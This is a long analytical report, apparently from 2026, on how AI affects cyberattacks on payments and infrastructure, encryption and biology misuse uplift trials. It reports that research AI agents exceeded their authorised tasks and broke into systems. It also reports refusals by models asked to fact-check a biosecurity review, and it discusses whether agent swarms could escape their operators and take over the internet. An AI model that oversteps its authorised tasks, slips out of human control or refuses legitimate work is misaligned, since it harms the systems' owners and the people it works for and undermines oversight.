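On 20 November, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described in an advisory unauthorised payments at companies that handle government-linked payments and at platforms that pay suppliers. Attackers had altered the business records or approvals that determine a payment, and the ordinary payment process then paid out. The clerk in the city finance office would have struggled to catch this, because checking an invoice against the original order is useless if somebody has changed the order too. CERT-In therefore advises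 organisations to verify the records behind a payment as well as the payment request.

CERT-In's advisory listed the use of AI agents against companies, government bodies and universities as a separate finding from the payment fraud. An earlier advisory does connect the two. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) quotes CERT-In on a campaign against Indian targets in which agents cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. CERT-In has given no total for the losses. India's cybercrime centre described the transfers as "multi-crore", and a crore is ten million rupees, so the sums were at least in the tens of millions of rupees, which is serious for a small lender but very far from catastrophic.

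CERT-In found that attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. An attack that takes a few hours can be over before staff return on Monday. Attackers also came back to organisations that had received a warning but repaired only part of the problem, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026).

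AI agents carried out some of the intrusions in India without a criminal behind them. CERT-In disclosed that these agents were under research and evaluation and had exceeded their authorised tasks. Older terminology would class these intrusions as accidents and the payment fraud as misuse, but a vulnerable system is exposed to both.

#### The United States

The FBI followed on 5 December 2026 with its notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which concerns the same sort of automated attack that the Swiss and Italians had described. The title is misleading for readers who know "super intelligence" from AI research, where it means a system far beyond human ability. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs the FBI to write "super intelligence", or "SI",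 instead of "AI".

According to the FBI, which named no victims, these campaigns have targeted organisations around the world since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI had already published an alert about one such tool on 13 November, and Constantin (2026), in *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure*, notes that the December notice extends the concern to such tools in general.

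The FBI recommends automating the first steps of containment, such as cutting off an infected computer or cancelling a stolen password, and having staff review them afterwards. It also advises organisations to build any AI system that reads outside material, such as suppliers' invoices, so that it cannot make payments or change records without a person's approval. It makes sense to automate containment but require approval for payments, because containment is easier to undo. A technician can reconnect a computer after a false alarm, though even an hour offline may do harm in a hospital, whereas a payment may be impossible to recover.

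### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

On 3 November, officials at the British NCSC described a surge in newly discovered flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are most likely consistent because they concern different flaws. In the second, the agency stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

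On the public evidence, AI's ability to find new flaws has so far led mainly to repairs, while attackers have mostly used AI to exploit known flaws faster and more cheaply. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the British NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, but that the most significant development would probably be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws. Defenders are currently benefiting from AI-assisted discovery. But attackers don't announce the new flaws they find, so if they were catching up, public evidence of it would be slow to emerge.

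There is a good case that defenders will gain more than attackers in the end. A maintainer has the complete code and can search it before anyone else sees it, while attackers often have to work from outside and avoid notice. One repair can protect every copy of a program, but an attacker has to break into the copies one at a time. An old program that nobody is changing also has a limited number of flaws, so if AI finds most of them and the maintainer repairs them, later models will have fewer to find, however capable they are. The thousand repairs to the Linux kernel suggest a worrying number of flaws, but attackers can no longer use those flaws against an up-to-date system.

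The British NCSC also envisions defences in which "red" agents look for weaknesses in an organisation's own systems and "blue" agents detect and contain intruders in real time, according to Futurescot. Some governments and companies want defenders to get the strongest models first, which would lengthen their lead over attackers.

These advantages belong mostly to people who write software or can afford a security team. The British agency itself thinks the most advanced AI could shift the balance towards attackers. According to the Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, AI has strong potential to improve defences in the future but makes attacks easier and faster in the near term. Much of the delay for defenders comes from installing repairs. A maintainer with an AI model can repair the booking program on Tuesday, but a clinic with one part-time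 technician still has the old version on Friday.

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 invented systems belong to organisations that adopt AI for testing and installing patches, and now fix half of their remaining unpatched systems every 5 days instead of every 30. The other 2,000 belong to small organisations overwhelmed by the patch wave, which now take 120 days to fix half of theirs. On day 60, about 2 of the 8,000 systems and 1,410 of the 2,000 are still unpatched. The total is just over 1,400, compared with 2,500 at the old pace, so defenders as a whole are better off. But the small organisations have nearly three times as many unpatched systems as the 500 they would have had at the old pace.

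Small organisations can become safer without winning the race. Schütz pointed out that an agent can't get into a system that has no weakness, and most of the weaknesses in the recent cases were ordinary. The Swiss agency's remedies are ordinary too. It tells companies to connect fewer systems to the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and give each user as little access as possible. None of this needs an AI model or a large budget. A system that isn't on the internet may still contain a flaw, but far fewer attackers can reach it. However, the same advice has been available for years, and the agents are now finding the organisations that ignored it.

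For the next year or two, attackers probably have the advantage against neglected systems, and defenders have it on well-maintained ones. Many breaches of well-maintained systems through newly discovered flaws would suggest that defenders are weaker than this. A fall in the share of flaws still open after a year would suggest they are stronger, and would be better evidence than another record number of repairs. The harm also depends greatly on which owners are slow to make repairs. Break-ins at the 2,000 systems would cause a lot of fraud and misery if the owners are dentists and small shops, but could threaten an essential service if some are water companies.

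## Cybersecurity: how a break-in becomes a failure of essential services

Criminals constantly break into organisations without disrupting essential services. Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group Orange, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, in which hackers steal data to sell or ransom. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that the company counted 7,100 cases in 2025 and another 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Hackers also stole $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance in 2026, the largest robbery in history. That is about a sixteenth of the $100 billion this report uses as its threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody lost water or power because of it.

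A few incidents affect essential services. How far they spread usually depends more on what the first victim was connected to than on how clever the break-in was.

### What keeps most break-ins small

A thief who breaks into a dentist's computer finds the dentist's files. The passwords there don't work at the practice across the road, and the two practices' computers aren't connected. Extortionists also have some reason to limit how far an attack spreads, because they want a victim who can pay, and wide disruption attracts police and intelligence agencies.

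The arithmetic of epidemics describes this fairly well. Suppose that each computer an intruder controls leads, on average, to *R* others before somebody stops it. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the expected total is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

With *R* at 0.5, the total is 2 computers; at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable computers or people intervene. So a small improvement in an attacker's tools may barely change the size of an outbreak in a well-divided network, but greatly increase it in a network where *R* was already close to 1.

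Many companies have flat networks, in which almost any computer can reach almost any other, so an intruder on one computer can reach nearly all the rest. Flat networks are cheap and convenient, and mergers tend to produce them. If a company with 10,000 computers divides them into 20 equal, sealed sections, an intruder in one section can reach only 500.

Attackers can get around these divisions through a shared supplier. If 5,000 firms take updates from the same software company, one break-in there can reach all of them. It can also harm them without reaching their systems, by cutting off a service they need.

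An attack on a company's office network can also disrupt its physical operations. Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Many operators have connected it to their office networks so that managers can see its data from their desks. In 2021, criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's office computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. As a precaution, the company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days.

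The damage from an attack is roughly the number of organisations affected, times the average daily harm to each, times the number of days recovery takes. If a town has a day's water in its tanks, losing its pumps for an afternoon causes little disruption, but losing them for a month is an emergency.

### Three failures from before AI agents

NotPetya, destructive software that the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, began spreading from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It arrived in updates to an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses widely used, then copied itself across the internal networks of companies that had the program in even one office. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files.

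Maersk, the Danish company that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Staff booked cargo by hand in the meantime, and the company estimated its losses at up to $300 million. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had knocked a machine in Ghana offline, because that machine held the only surviving copy of some records it needed to rebuild the network. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

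Change Healthcare passes insurance claims between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024, criminals got in through a login that didn't require a second proof of identity, and locked its systems with ransomware. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected it from other organizations to contain the attack. The outage harmed hospitals without the ransomware spreading to them, because they could no longer send bills or check a patient's insurance coverage. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, advanced about $9 billion to struggling providers, and reported costs of about $3.1 billion for the year. Most pharmacies could process claims again within weeks, but the main claims service took about nine months to return.

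A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the CrowdStrike failure on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and about 8.5 million computers had crashed by the time the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the customers for expensive security software include airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

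Technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken more than two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. Every affected company had its own staff working on repairs, so 97% of CrowdStrike's installations were running again within six days, according to the company.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | Change Healthcare, 2024 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
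|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sabotaged update | Ransomware at a shared supplier | Faulty update |
| Path | From the supplier's customers through flat networks | Loss of a service that hospitals and pharmacies relied on | Automatic delivery to customers |
| Cost | About $10 billion worldwide | About $3.1 billion to the owner in 2024 | $5.4 billion to large US companies |
| Recovery | Ten days for Maersk's main systems | Weeks for pharmacies, nine months for the main claims service | Six days for 97% of installations |

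The costs are not strictly comparable, since one is a government's worldwide estimate and the others leave out most of the victims. The true figures for 2024 were probably higher, but none of the recorded costs comes close to $100 billion.

Getting there would not take an entirely new kind of event, though. An attack that hit three times as many organisations as NotPetya and took three times as long to repair would cost about nine times as much, or $90 billion. Repair time may also depend on how many organisations are hit. Maersk could bring in outside specialists because most other companies didn't need them that week. If every port operator in Europe had been rebuilding its network at once, each would have waited longer for help.

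### Water and freezers in 2026

In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. Some utilities told residents to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later said the hackers had targeted more than 100 systems, all with equipment exposed to the internet (Kovacs 2026, *CISA*). The hackers changed passwords and network settings (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*).

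The campaign was serious, but it involved only about one in 500 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. A boil-water notice means only that the utility can't confirm the water is safe. Switching to manual operation seems to have worked where utilities did it, and a pump failure in one town does not spread to water systems in other states. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, and that support was growing for stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them.

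It is unclear whether the July hackers used AI. Sabin (2026) argues for a general trend in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, and that argument could be right even if these hackers did not use it. Control equipment that anyone could reach over the internet was an easy target long before language models.

In October, hackers set fridges and freezers in hundreds of European supermarkets to defrost by interfering with one manufacturer's controllers, according to *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (Arghire, 2026). *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least two French supermarkets using another maker's devices also had trouble. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) describes similar attacks in other countries three weeks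 later.

movetheneedle.news' *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026), which draws on Reuters and national media, describes problems that shops in seven countries reported on 2 November. Freezers in one Stockholm shop reached 50°C. Carrefour reported disruption at 15 Belgian stores, and a butcher near Antwerp lost an estimated €15,000 of meat. In Ireland, the problems affected one refrigeration model at 13 SuperValu stores. Monitoring systems alerted staff, who took the chilled food off sale, and the shops stayed open. CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* reports that more than 100 stores were affected in total and that investigators were looking for links to the earlier attacks.

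These attacks reached many shops because the shops had bought the same equipment, an ordinary commercial example of common-mode failure. The damage was limited because food retail is loosely coupled, so a customer who can't buy frozen peas can buy tinned ones or go to another shop.

AI's role in the attack on the freezers is again unclear. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) describes state-backed hackers working at new speed and scale, but that general trend doesn't show who or what carried out this attack.

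There is still reason to expect AI to matter more here. Attacks on OT used to need rare expertise and months of expensive planning. Wilson recounts that the planners of Stuxnet, the US and Israeli operation against Iran's nuclear programme, spent years preparing and built a replica of the equipment. Experts told the Financial Times that the balance between hackers and defenders had shifted most in OT. In September, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the situation as "not disastrous just yet". The number and variety of water utilities partly protect them, because attacking them one by one is slow work for people. An agent that could supply the expertise would weaken that protection, because its operator could run many copies at once.

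### When defenders cause the outage

AI's best-documented contribution to a failure of essential services in 2026 may have come from defenders' use of it. In November, outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all US air traffic and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. Wilson reports that US officials blamed a rush to update software. AI tools were finding flaws faster than organisations could safely install the fixes.

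Installing critical updates within a day carries a risk, because a faulty update can crash many machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Operators can reduce this risk by updating in stages. If a company updates 1% of its machines and watches them for two hours before updating the rest, an update that crashes machines immediately will take down only that 1%. The other machines stay exposed for two more hours to the vulnerability the update fixes.

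Switching a system off is another defence that can hurt the public. *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that British officials took 32 central government services offline as a precaution after finding critical flaws. A separate attack then forced the Department for Work and Pensions to disable online services for pensions and benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that this attack was "enabled by AI". That could mean anything from a better-written scam email to an AI agent that ran the whole operation, so his statement adds little to the evidence until investigators publish more.

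### Encryption as a shared component

Almost every system described so far relies on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps information secret and proves where it came from. It protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi, and helps to secure a city's electrical grid (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Most of the world uses the same few methods. That is sensible, because experts have tested them for decades, but a serious failure in one would affect everyone who uses it.

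On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Those computers may one day break some older cryptographic methods.

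The agencies did not name the companies or the methods, and it is unclear whether they know more than researchers have published. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly. Eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

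Two days before the warning, Anthropic had announced a theoretical result from unreleased Claude models that bears on two of the new standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers found that using the result would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issues the standards, assessed the result and remains confident in them, but still called for an accelerated transition (NIST, 2026). AI is therefore being used to test the new encryption while organisations are still adopting it, which is awkward but not a good reason to keep the old encryption.

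It is a good reason to make the next replacement easier. Specialists call the ability to change cryptographic methods without stopping operations cryptographic agility. NIST describes the work as reaching through applications, hardware and infrastructure, which is why it takes so long. An organisation first has to find out where it uses cryptography. According to Executive Gov's summary, CISA and a G7 working group recommend starting with the most important data, then listing the cryptography in use and what depends on it, and building replacements into routine equipment purchases. Some equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, so changing the method means buying a new machine.

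The first three post-quantum cryptography standards came out in 2024. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to switch digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Google recommends a 2029 deadline.

Those dates are later than they look, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it when they find a way. The NSA says adversaries are already doing so. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new methods takes *y* years, and someone breaks the old method in *z* years, then the owner is in trouble whenever:

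*x* + *y* > *z*

For example, a clinic that finishes moving to a new encryption method in 2031 and must keep records private for 20 years still relies on the old method until 2051. Breaking the old method in 2045 would expose any stored copies of records the clinic encrypted with it just before the move.

Signatures, which let a computer check that an update comes from its real maker, fail differently. A break would do harm from the day it happened, and it would compromise the updates that deliver repairs. Of everything in this section, a sudden practical break in a widely used method has the clearest route to catastrophe, because some equipment would stay exposed for years. No public evidence suggests that such a break is close, but forecasts of what AI can do in mathematics have been too low in 2026, so it would be unwise to assume there is time until 2035.

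### Could agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months, in Wilson's paraphrase. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, thinks such scenarios distract from what criminals and states already do with AI. "It's not as bad as people want to imagine," he told the Financial Times, but he thinks it is worse than most people realise. Lee believes defenders could win but expects that they won't.

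Both men run companies that sell to a worried public, so the evidence is a better guide than their standing. For now, more of the evidence supports Lee. Orange found that none of the 7,500 extortion hacks it tracked up to September was an automated attack run by AI, although some hackers may have used AI tools. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, says hackers mostly use AI to trick people into handing over their passwords, since there is no point in building something sophisticated when the simple method works. The attacks by AI agents that governments confirmed in November also relied on known weaknesses.

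This evidence has limits. Orange's count covers extortion, so it would miss espionage, and it ends before most of the national warnings about agents. Hutchins suspects that the strongest states are stockpiling their best tools, and outsiders see only the ones those states use. More fundamentally, Amodei was forecasting what systems that may exist next year could do, so a count of last summer's crimes can't refute him.

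For agents to take over the internet, *R* would have to stay above 1 even after defenders start responding, and across networks far more varied than those within one company. The agents would also need somewhere to run. A freezer controller can't host a large language model, and an AI company can cut off agents that use its own models, though not agents that use open-weight ones. Finding somewhere to run will become easier as smaller models improve.

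A campaign that kept growing after its human operators had lost control of it or gone to prison would support Amodei's view, as would agents re-entering networks faster than staff could clean them. Lee's view would be supported if losses kept rising but identifiable criminals and states were still behind them, with agents doing familiar jobs faster and stopping when their operators did. A huge outage alone would support neither view, because the rush to install updates caused several in a single week.

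For now, Lee's account fits the record better, and a repeat of NotPetya with faster tools looks much more likely than the loss of the whole internet. If September 2027 passes quietly, Amodei will have been wrong about the date, though not necessarily about the danger. The disagreement matters less for a water company than it might seem. Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain the threat from agents. Dividing a network and keeping backups offline would help against an extortion gang and also lower *R* for a swarm. Staff who can run the pumps by hand are useful in either case.

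## Biology: what AI assistance changes for someone attempting misuse

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, because the attack and its target are both software. In biology, a language model can explain a laboratory procedure, but a person still has to perform it with equipment and living material, and experiments often fail even for professionals. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much a model helps the person using it, and the best way to find out is to watch people attempt laboratory work with a model's help.

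### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the means they already had. Suppose 30 out of 100 students pass a chemistry practical after a term with a chatbot. To tell whether the chatbot helped, we need another 100 students to take the same practical after a term without one. If 28 of them pass, the chatbot made almost no difference, and if 10 pass, it tripled the pass rate.

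Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it is the easiest alternative to get. But the internet keeps changing, and search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers who want a comparison group without AI have to block them. In tests in April 2026, Anthropic instead measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. The same person using the same model would show less uplift against today's internet than against the tools of 2023, although the danger would be identical.

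Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference also matters. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% triples it, but the increase is only 0.2 percentage points, and almost everyone still fails.

Many trials use models without their usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The results therefore overstate the help someone would get from the public product. They better reflect the help available from an equally capable open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

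### What benchmarks measure

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks. Models have since passed the experts and now get close to full marks on most of these benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the harder benchmarks, asks about practical problems and includes images. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the test, compared with an average of 22% for experts.

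*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers, mostly to examine what AI biosecurity benchmarks measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is considerable, because experts write the test questions in technical language and supply all the relevant facts, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant or notice that the AI's answer is wrong.

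Biology benchmarks were more useful when models did badly on them, because a model that couldn't answer the questions was unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A high score doesn't show that a model would help, since written questions don't test whether it can guide someone through practical work.

### Planning exercises and the decision of 2025

In January 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of one of the first exercises with human participants. Thirty-six people in small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert graders found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. However, the teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result partly reflects those refusals.

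Anthropic avoided that problem in its own trials by removing the safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapon, with either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it compared.

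In a small trial, participants who made plans with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. One or two unusually able people can move the average of such small groups a long way, and a better plan on paper may still fail. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out meaningful help to people with basic technical training, though it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block conversations about biological weapons.

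Doubt was enough to justify the safeguards, which seems reasonable when a mistake could kill a great many people and a filter causes some inconvenience. But the safeguards do obstruct legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work with obvious dangerous uses. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review, but nearly every model refused, and he eventually did the checking by hand.

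METR argues that companies should build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good filters take months to develop, and practice with real customers helps reduce false alarms.

### Novices at a keyboard

Two trials from February 2026 tested beginners more rigorously. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares them and calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically.

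*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices only on computer-based biology benchmarks, with or without language models. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The effect is large by either measure, and on several benchmarks it brought the novices close to the experts' level or beyond it.

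The exception was a benchmark of long written tasks, on which novices scored 58% without a model and 53% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only one benchmark, but it deserves more attention than its place in the results suggests, because long tasks are closer to real work than short questions are.

### Novices in a laboratory

The other trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports, tested 153 people in a laboratory. They had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Everyone had the same equipped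 laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who graded their work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for a longer virology procedure. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 people without access.

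Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
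|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest out, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

With only nine successes in total, the trial does not prove that the models were useless. The data fit any effect from cutting success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to succeed. At the rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

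The group with models did better on most of the smaller measures. On one core task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, and on average they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, modest help is the best single reading of the trial, and a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025 looks very unlikely.

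### Why the scores and the laboratory disagree

The same generation of models could outscore virologists on a test but barely help a student at the bench, partly because some laboratory skill is physical. Participants with and without access to models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show careful technique. Participants with models lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while those without became more convinced that AI would have helped.

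Another part of the explanation is how people used the models. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the task where Hong and colleagues could check this, so more access alone doesn't seem to be enough.

The trial's conditions were harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to ask a human for advice, while a determined person could keep trying for a year or get that advice. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it tested the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project themselves. The trial also did not test organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a history of past weapons programmes, Sonia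 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even well-funded programmes struggled because the know-how was spread across teams that managers failed to keep together.

The advice itself is another factor. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that begins with a decision people can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models seemed to have decided correctly, but only 12 finished the task. That 21% success rate suggested poor lab technique. They found from the notebooks that only 29 had worked from a correct decision, which raises the success rate to 41%.

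So the models had often given bad advice, and many of the failures that looked physical had begun with decisions made at the computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials had decided correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who decided correctly may also have been the better experimenters. It also covers only one task, and very few people completed all three.

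### Stronger models and more skilled users

Laboratory trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and its results appeared about six months after the last session. METR, in a piece by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that companies released four leading models while the trial was running, and proposes a new trial about every six months. Public evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from written exercises that Anthropic ran on its own products.

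In April, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a demanding but already published piece of laboratory work. Graders checked each plan at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. The ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 fatal mistakes, and the twelve who used the stronger Mythos Preview made 4.3. Those with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete plan, and the best one had two fatal mistakes. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect plan, there would be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

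Averages like these can mislead readers about how close a model is to being dangerous. If each of the 18 points were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, an average of 6.6 mistakes would mean a (1 − 6.6/18)^18, or about 0.03%, chance of a plan with none. With 4.3 mistakes the chance is about 0.7%, and with 1.8, the level at which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, it is 15%. Cutting the mistakes by about a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, makes a flawless plan some 27 times more likely but still very rare, and the next improvement of similar size could matter much more. Real mistakes are not independent, since almost everyone probably gets the same few hard points wrong, so the real chance of a flawless plan may stay low for longer and then rise suddenly when a model gets those points right.

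By June the results were stronger. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to six teams, each made up of a biologist and a skilled user of language models, to work on a defensive problem in crop science. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Six teams is a very small sample, and all of them had the model, so the trial did not measure how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. But if a model can replace years of specialised study, it weakens one of the barriers to misuse that people have relied on.

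A separate exercise on misuse, with five teams of three, was less alarming. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results from Anthropic's November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In two research exercises, 27 of the 32 participants thought the work would have been impossible in the time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed part of the weakness to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a small variation on existing work for something new. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher danger level, but doubts that this kind of test will give warning when a later model reaches it.

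Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This overall assessment indicates more risk than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. No laboratory trial has tested it, and it is based on written exercises, expert opinion and a policy of assuming the higher risk when the evidence is unclear.

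### Is inexperience still a barrier?

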